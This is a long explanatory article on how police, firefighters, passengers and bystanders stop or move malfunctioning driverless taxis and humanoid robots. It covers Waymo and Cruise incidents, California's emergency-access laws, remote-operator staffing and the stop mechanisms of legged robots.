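On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished a software update to fix this on 6 November.

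Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meeting those conditions would make blocking work better, but it would not give an officer at the roadside any control over the car. An officer who meets a taxi that misreads the road would still have to get in its way.

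### When the car moves off again

A self-driving car waiting behind an obstacle has made only the equivalent of a category 2 stop, and people nearby may see no warning before it sets off.

Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive off to clear the way.

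Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with this fault. It finished updating the cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and most of the violations in question came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

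The same rule might undermine a police block. Cars should make way for a patrol car, so parking one in front of a taxi could, in principle, cause the taxi to drive away. There is no sign that this happened on I-280.

A stopped car can also start moving again when it loses sight of the person who stopped it. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic followed a collision in which one of its cars had obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the underlying fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Most human drivers would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing van still wants them to wait.

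The worst known case of a self-driving car moving off again after stopping happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but it ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

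The taxi's software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the taxi set off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

One of the taxi's side cameras had her legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them as belonging to a person. She was not trying to stop the taxi, but someone who fell while trying to block one could end up in the same position.

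Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here it added to her injuries. The taxi stopped and then drove off on its own, and bystanders had little time to intervene even if they had known how. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay put after collisions like this one.

Putting a person in charge of the car's next movement can reduce this danger. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. An agent can still make a mistake, but one who has spoken to people at the scene is more likely to know whether someone is under the car.

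### When blocking can be relied on

Blocking works best with a large vehicle that the software will recognise as a vehicle. The vehicle has to block every path the car might take, and stay there. On a freeway, slowing down ahead of the car is safer than putting a stationary obstacle in its path. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from the Tesla and the I-280 taxi, and some failed attempts may never have made the news.

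In both cases, the car could still brake for a vehicle in front. The Tesla's problem was its driver, and the taxi's was how its software interpreted the police's actions. But if a car's sensors or object recognition are faulty, the fault that makes people want to stop it may also keep it from braking for them. Somebody at the roadside usually can't tell which kind of problem a car has.

Even a successful block only gives somebody time to put the car in park, cut its power or get a remote operator to immobilise it.

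Blocking a car with one's own body is far more dangerous, mostly because of the car's speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs about 16 metres to stop. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the car will hit them at about 30 km/h even if its software works perfectly. At 5 km/h, the same car stops in less than a metre. These illustrative figures assume that the software recognises the person immediately. If it doesn't, the car may not slow down at all.

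Trained officers are also vulnerable when they have no car around them. On another stretch of I-280, a Tesla hit a CHP motorcycle officer and threw him from his bike. He was there to start a traffic break after a report of a leaf blower in the road, according to KTVU's *Tesla crashes into CHP motorcycle officer, ejecting him from bike*. KTVU doesn't report whether driver assistance was on, so the crash is evidence about the danger of the job, not about automation.

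Nobody on foot should try to stop a self-driving car moving at traffic speed. Standing in front of one that has stopped or is barely creeping is less dangerous, but the person needs room to step clear because it may move without warning. An officer at the 2023 fire gave his colleagues sound advice about a car that had just driven past a lit flare: "I wouldn't get in front of a robot."

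## Getting into a driverless car, or through to its remote operator

Companies that run driverless taxis have planned ways for outsiders to take control of one. A police officer or firefighter can get in and use the manual override, if the car has one, or reach the company's remote operator by phone or through a speaker in the car. Either method can get the car switched off or parked out of the way, so nobody has to hold it in place as the officers on I-280 did.

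To override the car, a person must know the procedure, and the car must be stationary, with a door that opens, a steering wheel and some battery charge. To reach the remote operator, the person must find the right number or code, have a phone signal and get through to an operator who is free. The operator then has to understand the scene from the car's cameras and the caller's description, and the link to the car has to work. In the best-documented cases of police driving a Waymo taxi away, the officer contacted Waymo before taking the wheel, so a jammed phone line could delay both methods.

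Waymo's remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). When the car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to an agent, who replies with guidance, such as a way through a construction zone. A more experienced team based in the United States handles police, collisions and towing.

This works if the software detects that something is wrong. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, argues in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the cars often fail to detect a problem and so never send a request for help. Someone outside the car then has to report the problem.

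### The broken window on Hayes Street

In late January 2023, an empty Cruise car approached a fire on Hayes Street in San Francisco. In the fire department's incident report, which Mission Local obtained, a firefighter wrote that the car would not stop rolling into the scene and was going to run over the hoses. The firefighter reported shouting at it twice, banging on the bonnet with a fist, and then smashing the window, after which the car stopped.

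Cruise disagreed. The company's reply was that the car had tried to pull over and had already stopped, as it was supposed to, according to Templeton (2023), in *San Francisco Fire Dept. Decided They Should Smash The Window*. (Templeton dates the incident to 21 January and Mission Local to 22 January.)

Both sides accept that the firefighter broke the window and that the car stopped, but they disagree about which happened first. The firefighter was standing next to the car, but it's hard to tell exactly when a creeping car stops, and anyone who has just broken a window has a reason to remember breaking it as necessary. Cruise had the car's data, but it also had an equally good reason to defend the car. A timed record of the car's speed, matched to the moment the glass broke, would settle the matter.

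Both accounts could also be nearly right. The car may have been finishing its manoeuvre as the firefighter swung, in which case the blow didn't stop it. Breaking a window would not obviously make a car brake, although an impact sensor or an alarmed remote operator might conceivably have stopped it. The incident is therefore poor evidence that smashing a window stops a driverless car, but much better evidence that a bystander may be unable to tell whether the car has stopped for good.

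A reader of Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, commented that a stationary machine is still a hazard if it can start again without warning, and that a fire crew may break the glass if the developers haven't put something like a big red button on the outside. Templeton replied that the car had a phone number to call and a display showing whether it had stopped. Cruise's training material covered the display, though he accepted that firefighters might not remember it.

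The reader has the stronger argument, at least where people are working around the car, because a car whose display reads "stopped" could still drive over a hose a few seconds later.

Three months later, another San Francisco crew did get through to Cruise. On 26 April 2023, a driverless car stopped just behind a fire engine on Pine Street. Firefighters prodded it and pounded on the windows until the driver's window rolled down, then talked to a Cruise employee over the car's radio. The employee apologised for the "inconvenience" and said that a team was working on moving the car, but it didn't move straight away.

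Cruise had made a 19-minute training video for emergency crews more than a year earlier. In it, according to Mission Local, the company repeatedly tells crews to phone it and defer to its specialists. The video also shows firefighters how to saw through a disabled car without electrocuting themselves.

### Police officers who drove the car away

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin, Texas. A Waymo taxi picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. In a bystander's video, a woman pleads with the car to go and a man suggests they need to get into it.

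A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo, following the company's guide for emergency crews. It took him about 30 seconds to get in. He then took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo told Axios that the episode lasted under three minutes.

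The override probably can't work much better than this on a busy street. The officer followed an established procedure, the car had a steering wheel, and Waymo answered promptly, but the ambulance still had to find another route. Local emergency officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and highway patrol officers led stranded drivers back against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo taxi with one passenger in the back seat at first tried to continue south. According to The Almanac, an officer phoned Waymo's dispatchers, who authorised him to drive it. He drove the taxi back to the exit the same way as the other cars and left it in a park-and-ride lot.

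The officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. The office had a reason to cite a striking number, since Cortese was promoting a bill about this problem, but half an hour is plausible for an officer who was also directing traffic around a fire.

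The I-280 fire also shows why a person at the wheel can be better than a remote adviser. A self-driving car should almost never drive the wrong way up a freeway, but a police officer can decide that the rule doesn't apply and drive accordingly. The highway patrol stressed afterwards that the car was never in autonomous mode while it was going the wrong way.

Dallas had a similar incident after a fatal apartment explosion in 2026, according to *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, on the car blog Guessing Headlights. Waymo had launched in Dallas the week before the Austin shooting, and the city's emergency officials were still working out their procedures for driverless cars when The Texas Tribune asked in March. San Antonio, where Waymo launched the same week, had already trained its police and fire crews.

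These cars were mostly stuck, so the people around them needed a way to move them rather than stop them. The I-280 car had been heading the wrong way for the situation, but it was caught in a traffic jam by the time the officer got in. Nobody can scan a code on the side of a car moving at 30 mph or climb into its driver's seat. The cases are therefore good evidence that an override can clear a road, but they offer almost no evidence that it can stop a runaway car. Something else has to bring the car to rest first, as happened in 2023 when police got a Waymo into park after it had crept past a lit flare.

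### When the phone line is busy

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out much of San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis began stopping in the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and waited 53 minutes on one call, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

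The same analysis found 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The Star reports this as nearly 1,600 cars, but the number of cars may have been lower because one car can stop several times.

A phone line works well for one stuck car but poorly when an event affects the whole fleet, because every car needs help just when every dispatcher is calling. Waymo said in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 cars. If all 1,593 stops had come at once and each had taken two minutes of an agent's time, 70 agents would have needed about 45 minutes to handle them. This is only a rough guide, since the real stops were spread out and some cars may have set off again unaided, but it makes a 53-minute wait less surprising.

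Waymo's figures work out to roughly 43 cars per agent. The Assembly analysis cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person supervises automated vehicles best with five to seven of them, and can handle up to nine for short periods. With only three, supervisors tended to meddle and mistake normal driving for a fault. The comparison with Waymo is loose, because its agents answer requests rather than watch cars continuously, and not all of the cars are on the road at once. The research still suggests that an agent who has just picked up a call about an unfamiliar street will need some time to understand the situation.

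A remote agent can also misunderstand the scene. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus because an agent had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary NTSB report described by The Texas Tribune. A caller at the roadside might have corrected the mistake, but the query came from the car, and nobody on the street was talking to the agent.

Waymo prepared much more carefully for San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of any that got stuck. More than two hours before the show, the centre was already receiving reports of stalled Waymos. Several cars had flat batteries, and tow trucks couldn't get to them through the traffic. The Star reports that it took two hours to clear them. An override is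 little use in a car with a flat battery, and a technician driving to the car gets stuck in the same traffic.

### What a passenger can do

The person closest to the controls of a driverless taxi is often a passenger. Waymo's passengers can press a button to call for support, or ask the car to pull over. A pull-over request is weaker than an emergency stop, because the software keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. This makes sense on an ordinary trip, since stopping suddenly in a fast lane would be dangerous, but passengers have less reason to rely on it when the software is making bad driving decisions.

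Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco in May 2026 when their Waymo entered a highway lane that was closed for construction. Slade told a reporter that the car swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed. It wove past a truck and workers while highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted for it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own.

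Unlike the cars in Austin and Dallas, this one was moving fast and several people wanted it to stop. Neither of the designed routes helped, because the officers could not get in and the couple inside could not reach anyone. At 60 mph, a car travels another mile for each minute spent waiting for an answer. A pull-over request might have worked better, but the software that had failed to treat the lane as closed would have chosen where to stop.

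Rose Peterson was in a Waymo on the night of the July fireworks when a man ran into the road and lit a firework in front of it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded. Peterson could smell burning, but the car kept going until it stalled at another intersection, which allowed her and her fiancé to get out and walk.

### What California has required since July 2026

California has the most detailed answer to these problems. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code came into force on 1 July 2026, under a law passed in 2024. The text published by FindLaw gives emergency officials three ways to reach a driverless car:

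- A company must staff a free emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a remote operator must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice device through which an official standing near it can reach an operator, also within 30 seconds.
- If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them to do so.

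The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The operator therefore has more power than an adviser who only answers queries from the software. The section also requires the operator to have "situational awareness" of all the company's cars on public roads. No one person can literally have that for a fleet the size of Waymo's. A more realistic reading is a dashboard that shows where each car is and whether it is moving, though this may not be enough for the operator to understand why a police officer is shouting.

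The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The section sets no deadline for the operator to identify the car, understand the problem and act. At 5 mph, a car travels about 67 metres in the 30 seconds before anyone has to answer. If explaining the problem takes another 20 seconds, the car will have gone about 112 metres, far enough to cross a fire scene. The table applies the same speed to other delays. The Austin car was stationary, so its distance is only for comparison.

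| Delay | Time | Distance at 5 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait allowed before an operator answers | 30 seconds | 67 m |
| Getting in and taking over in Austin | About 90 seconds | 200 m |
| Longest delay allowed before a company relays an order to leave an area | 2 minutes | 270 m |
| Longest reported wait on the phone during the blackout | 53 minutes | 7.1 km |

The rule is still a big improvement on a 53-minute wait. Thirty seconds is reasonable for a stuck car but much too slow for one about to drive over a hose 10 metres away. At 5 mph, the car would reach the hose in under five seconds.

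Section 38751 also lets emergency officials send a geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. The message can be as simple as a street address or an intersection, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A geofence set up early could keep a taxi away from the firefighters, which is better than having to stop it once it arrives. It doesn't help the first crew on the scene, who have to deal with any cars that arrive before someone has had time to send a message.

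A geofence can also set stopped cars moving while people are working around them, because cars already inside the area have to leave. A firefighter who wants a particular car to stay where it is would need to tell the operator separately.

The California DMV adopted matching regulations on 28 April 2026. They set the 30-second and two-minute limits and also require annual updates to companies' plans for dealing with emergency crews, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Police can now issue a notice to the company when its car commits a moving violation.

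The regulations also gave the DMV milder penalties. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke them, a step so drastic that a regulator may hesitate to take it. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, speed or locations. The freeway ban it imposed on Waymo in November was one such restriction.

Section 38751 gives only police and firefighters the right to use the override. An ambulance crew blocked by a taxi can call the operator, but the section doesn't entitle them to take the wheel unless they are also firefighters. Passengers and passers-by get no rights under it. It also exempts commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from the requirements for a voice device and override access, and leaves the DMV to decide what they need. The April regulations opened California's roads to driverless lorries of that size, which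 are much harder to block than a taxi.

### The steering wheel that a 2026 bill left out

Section 38751 grants access to an override only if the car has one. Waymo's cars do, but the cars that Zoox, an American robotaxi company, builds for driverless service have no steering wheel. To close this gap, the March 2026 version of Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have required every commercial driverless car to have an emergency steering wheel that emergency crews, tow operators and trained staff could use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

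By June, the bill no longer required a steering wheel, but it did require an override that would let people at the scene disable a car, put it in neutral and turn it off. The Assembly Committee on Transportation wanted to weaken the bill further, so that only cars with driving controls would need an override. In its analysis, the committee noted that Zoox's cars had no steering wheel and warned that federal law generally stops states from setting vehicle safety standards that conflict with national ones.

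The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), does not require an override in any car. If a commercial car lacks manual controls and an override, the company's remote staff must instead be able to do the following:

- put the car in neutral so that an emergency official can move it,
- make it move as the official directs, or
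- turn it off and keep it stationary until an official says otherwise.

The requirement to keep a car stationary is the most useful for stopping it. It resembles ISO's rule that an emergency stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and it would prevent the kind of restart that injured the woman under the Cruise taxi in 2023. But the official still has to ask a remote worker to do it. The wording also joins the three abilities with "or", so a company might argue that providing one of them is enough, even though a car that can only be put in neutral could roll on a hill.

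The loss of the steering wheel probably matters more for clearing a stopped car off the road than for stopping a moving one, because nobody outside the car could have used the wheel until the car was stationary. A well-placed exterior switch would do more for a person facing a creeping taxi, but the final law doesn't require one.

Other parts of the law are more relevant to the blackout. From 2028, companies must have enough staff and communications capacity to respond immediately to all requests for remote help, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car. That exception is awkward because a power cut that disrupts the cars can also take down mobile networks. When a failure affects much of a fleet, the company must tell local authorities where its cars are and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely.

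An early version of the bill would have required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes. Industry opponents objected that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits, and legislators replaced the limit with guidelines that the DMV must write by July 2028. A court will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Any time the car spent in the way before the request doesn't count.

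### The federal letter and the experience of emergency crews

On 8 July 2026, a week after California's rules took effect, Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars. He described "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases".

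The letter names no company, although Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be the obvious target. The letter is a call to action, not a binding rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and it sets no performance standard. NHTSA told developers it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and by mid-August it had met with several developers.

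Morrison asked for cars that recognise an emergency and keep out of the way. If developers achieve that, fewer people will need to stop a car. He did not ask for a better way to stop a car that fails to do this, which is a serious omission because many of the incidents began with software misreading a scene.

NHTSA had already begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars and on new guidance for developers, its first major update since 2017, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In late July, San Francisco's mayor backed a federal bill that would require companies to staff a hotline for emergency crews, according to The Star. The bill would also require regulators to set minimum rules for letting ambulance crews move a robotaxi, which suggests no such federal standard exists yet.

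The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would allow certain driverless cars to have no manual controls and would supersede state and local laws on the subject. In an April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it speculative whether the act would pass. If it passed in that form, California's rules on overrides and phone lines could be at risk.

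Evidence from the crews comes mostly from interviews and incident records. The Police Executive Research Forum, a US organisation for police leaders, talked to officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reports that the cars struggled with irregular street closures and did not always respond properly to officers directing traffic. These interviews can identify recurring problems, but they can't show how common the problems are or how many officers would know how to take over a car.

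The City and County of San Francisco complained in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that eye contact, simple gestures and a conversation on the spot are much faster than the substitutes companies offer. City records showed unexpected stops lasting from minutes to hours, and Cruise did not disclose how long its own stops had lasted. The presentation predates the 30-second rule, but its comparison still holds because an officer can wave a human driver back in a second or two, without a phone.

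Training can shorten the remaining steps. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at over 150 agencies. The Austin officer's quick work suggests that such training is useful, though one case doesn't show how the other trainees would perform. PERF's officials also pointed out that vehicles and procedures differ between companies. A Zoox, for example, has no steering wheel, so an officer who has learned to scan the code on a Waymo and climb into the driver's seat couldn't take control of a Zoox the same way.

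## Holding down a robot that will not stop

Unlike a moving taxi, a humanoid robot is small enough for a few people to grab and hold back. Staff at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, had to grab a dancing robot in early 2026 when it began hitting a table. A customer's video of the struggle spread widely that March.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

The restaurant belongs to Haidilao, a Chinese chain. Its robot greets customers, dances, makes heart shapes with its hands and gives high-fives, but doesn't serve food, according to an employee's account in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). The employee described the robot as remote-controlled, so it was not autonomous in the sense of choosing its own acts; a person chose them.

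In the two-minute video, as KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes it, the robot waves its arms and kicks its legs while customers laugh and film. Then it gets too close to a table, and its hands slap the surface and send chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggles to pull it away, so two more help. The robot keeps marching in place while all three hold it. Its sauce-covered hands also keep swinging, and Ngo reports that all three workers have to duck repeatedly.

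One of the three workers was also trying to switch the robot off. Ngo describes a worker grabbing it from behind while trying to get into its control app. ThePrint's *A robot went rogue at a Chinese food restaurant in California* describes a worker holding it back by the neck while operating a phone. Unlocking a phone and finding the right command is fiddly anyway, and this worker probably had only one hand free. The robot kept going for about another minute after it hit the table, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

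Staff eventually deactivated the robot, and it froze in the middle of a dance move. Most legged robots sag or collapse when they lose power, so this one may have made only a category 2 stop, holding its pose with the motors still on.

An employee told the Mercury News that the damage came to "a few spilled sauces," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*. It could have been much worse, because hot pot diners cook their food in boiling broth at the table. Dragging the robot backwards didn't stop the dance, but it was sensible because it moved the arms away from the broth.

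### A malfunction or the wrong dance

Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control." The company said the robot was closer to a table than usual because a guest had asked for it, and that the limited space affected its movement. It also described the robot's actions as preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). Technology columnist Boran reports in *The robot didn’t go rogue* that Haidilao called the routine "celebration mode".

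The employee who spoke to the Mercury News blamed human error, saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space." ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that an employee had apparently selected the high-energy act by accident. Both explanations could be true, since the robot could have been doing an unintended dance in too small a space. The first employee's account explains more, because a gentler dance beside the same table might have done no harm.

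Both accounts rule out a fault, and both may be right, but the robot was still a runaway machine. Haidilao's claim that it was not "out of control" is harder to accept, because three staff members spent about a minute trying to control it.

Mugglehead's *Viral clip shows robot smashing dishes at Haidilao busting a move* attributes the episode to a suspected software glitch and suggests the robot was a Lingxi X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, but notes that nobody had confirmed this. The model matters because its manual would show what stop controls the staff had.

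No one outside the restaurant seems to know whether the robot had an emergency stop, either. eWeek reports that Joanna Stern, a technology analyst for NBC News, "confirmed" that it had to have a kill switch, but she seems to have inferred this, reasonably, from how companies build robots rather than from knowledge of this one. Boran leaves the question open. The video doesn't settle it, because workers would reach for a phone whether the robot had no button or had one they didn't know about.

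Boran argues that switching off a robot should be obvious, immediate and practised, and should not depend on an app on one employee's phone. The video supports this whether or not the robot had a stop button. At the very least, someone should have been holding a remote control throughout the performance.

### A kick in a Russian shop

Security-camera footage that began circulating around 1 September 2026 appears to show a more violent struggle in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. According to Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, a customer offers the robot his hand, gets no response and pushes its shoulder. An employee then seems to touch the robot's back. The robot takes a fighting stance and aims several kicks at the customer. Another man runs in and blocks the robot until he and the employee can stop it.

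The customer dodged, and the shop sent the robot to be restarted, according to *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Accounts differ on how hard the robot was to stop. *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), from Slovenia's Monitor, reports that two employees barely managed to stop it, while *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil*, from the Czech Novinky, reports that staff switched it off fairly quickly.

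The shop probably staged the fight. Tom's Guide traced the clip to the shop's Instagram account, which has many joke videos about the same robot. A woman behind the counter hardly reacts to the fight. The employee's touch may have started the robot's fighting routine. According to *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (Jin, 2026), the shop had made no official comment by 3 September.

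The clip is therefore poor evidence that pushing a robot can provoke it, or that these two men could have stopped a robot they weren't expecting to fight. But if the footage is real, they did step within range of a kicking machine, and even a staged kick can hit someone. Monitor reports that a few weeks earlier, at a martial arts show in the Chinese city of Urumqi, a robot doing a roundhouse kick accidentally hit a child in the stomach.

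### A robot with its feet off the ground

Engineers often hang a humanoid robot from a frame during tests so that it can't fall. A video that spread in May 2025 shows an H1, an adult-sized humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, hanging from a small crane near two men. The robot suddenly begins to thrash its arms and legs, dragging the crane and knocking over a computer while the men back away.

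Two months later, Cix Liv, the head of a robot-fighting company called REK, posted a similar clip of an H1 and explained what had gone wrong. While the robot's feet were off the ground, his team had run a program that controls its whole body. Liv was describing only his own robot, but the same thing might have happened in the earlier video.

A balancing robot measures its tilt and moves its legs and body to correct it. This works because its feet push against the floor. When the robot is hanging in the air, the same movements don't have the expected effect, so the program may keep making larger corrections, which can look like panic. A thermostat responds in a similar way when it turns the heating up because a window is open.

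Lifting a small humanoid off the floor to stop it from going anywhere could make its movements wilder. If people pull on it, its balance program may treat the pull as a disturbance and make the robot step or swing an arm to compensate. The robot can therefore end up working against the people restraining it without detecting that they are there.

The frame keeps a suspended robot from falling far, so the engineers can cut its power at once, an option that people in a restaurant or shop don't have.

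### A boy's finger in a chess robot

On 19 July 2022, at a tournament in Moscow, a chess-playing robot arm gripped and broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The arm was fixed in place. In a video The Guardian described, it pins the boy's finger for several seconds before a woman and three men rush in and free him.

Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the Russian news agency TASS that the boy had moved again without giving the robot time to respond. Lazarev also thought that the robot's operators had overlooked something. The second point is more useful because children reach across a chessboard quickly, and the safety of a machine that can break a finger shouldn't depend on them waiting.

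The adults had to free the boy's finger as well as stop the arm, and an emergency stop might not have done both. Many robot arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. A gripper may also keep its hold so that it doesn't drop a heavy part on someone. In that case, pressing the button would have stopped the arm but left the finger trapped.

In Moscow, four adults pulled a boy free from a robot arm, although pulling could have made his injury worse. If the arm had been stronger, they might not have been able to free him. People trying to free someone from a robot therefore need to know how to open the gripper or move the joints by hand.

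### Four ways to switch off a legged robot

Legged robots usually have some combination of a button on the body, a handheld remote, an app and a removable battery for stopping them. The stopping methods differ considerably between two widely sold models, Unitree's G1 and Spot, from the American company Boston Dynamics. The G1 is a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall that weighs around 35 kilograms. Spot is a four-legged robot of similar weight that companies use mainly to inspect industrial sites.

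A button on the body doesn't need a radio link, but someone has to touch the robot to use it. Spot has a button at the rear that locks out its motors. The G1's power button is on its battery, and Unitree instructs users to switch the robot off with a short press followed by a press of at least two seconds. This sequence prevents accidental shutdowns, but the button is hard to hold for two seconds when the robot is swinging its arms. The fuel cut-off on the runaway CSX locomotive also had to be held down.

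An operator with a handheld remote can stop the robot while staying out of its reach. On the G1, pressing two buttons together puts the robot into a damping mode, in which the motors stop driving the joints and only resist their movement. This can be very quick if the operator is already holding the remote and remembers the combination. An employee who has left the remote behind the counter must fetch it first, and a colleague who has never used it may not know which buttons to press.

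An app can do the same job and is convenient for choosing a dance, but it is a poor way to stop one quickly. Somebody must have the right phone, unlock it, open the app, wait for a connection and find the command.

Pulling out the battery may be the hardest method to carry out on a moving robot, though it sounds like the most certain. The person has to get close to the body, find the latch and pull. Nobody could sensibly try this while Spot was walking, because its battery is in its underside and the robot normally rolls onto its side so that a person can change it.

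The methods that work without a radio link or a phone bring people within reach of the robot's limbs. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least two metres away from Spot when it is operating, which is impossible for anyone grappling with it.

The force at close range is considerable. Unitree lists a maximum torque of 90 newton-metres for the knee of the basic G1. At a point on the shin 0.3 metres from the joint, that comes to

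90 ÷ 0.3 = 300 newtons,

which is about the weight of a 30-kilogram load. A leg in motion can hit harder than this, because it also has momentum. Fingers are at risk even when the robot is moving slowly, since the gap on the inside of a knee or elbow closes as the joint bends.

Holding a robot from behind, as the Cupertino worker did, may be less safe than holding a person that way. The G1's waist can turn about 155 degrees to either side, farther than a person's, so a worker with both arms round its hips could end up facing its chest and hands.

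### Why a power cut makes a robot fall

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so cutting the power starts a fall. The energy available is

E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. For a 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor,

E = 35 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 240 joules.

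That is the energy of a 10-kilogram sack dropped from about 2.5 metres. A real fall would release slightly less, about 205 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 centimetres up. Not all of that energy would go into a person the robot landed on, but it would still be a nasty blow for an adult and could be very dangerous for a toddler.

People have very little time to get clear of a falling robot, whether its joints go limp or stay stiff. If the joints go limp, the robot crumples roughly where it stands, and its centre of mass could reach the floor in as little as 0.4 seconds. If they stay stiff, it topples like a plank and can hit someone standing more than a metre away. A rigid, evenly built robot 1.4 metres tall that starts at a 5-degree lean takes about 1.1 seconds to land, and its head hits the floor at around 6.4 metres per second, or 23 km/h.

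The alternative to cutting motor power immediately is a controlled sit-down, in which the robot lowers itself to the ground first. Boston Dynamics' software for Spot has a command for each. Spot also has a loss-of-signal stop, which requires a controller to keep checking in with the robot. If the check-ins stop, the robot sits down and then cuts the power.

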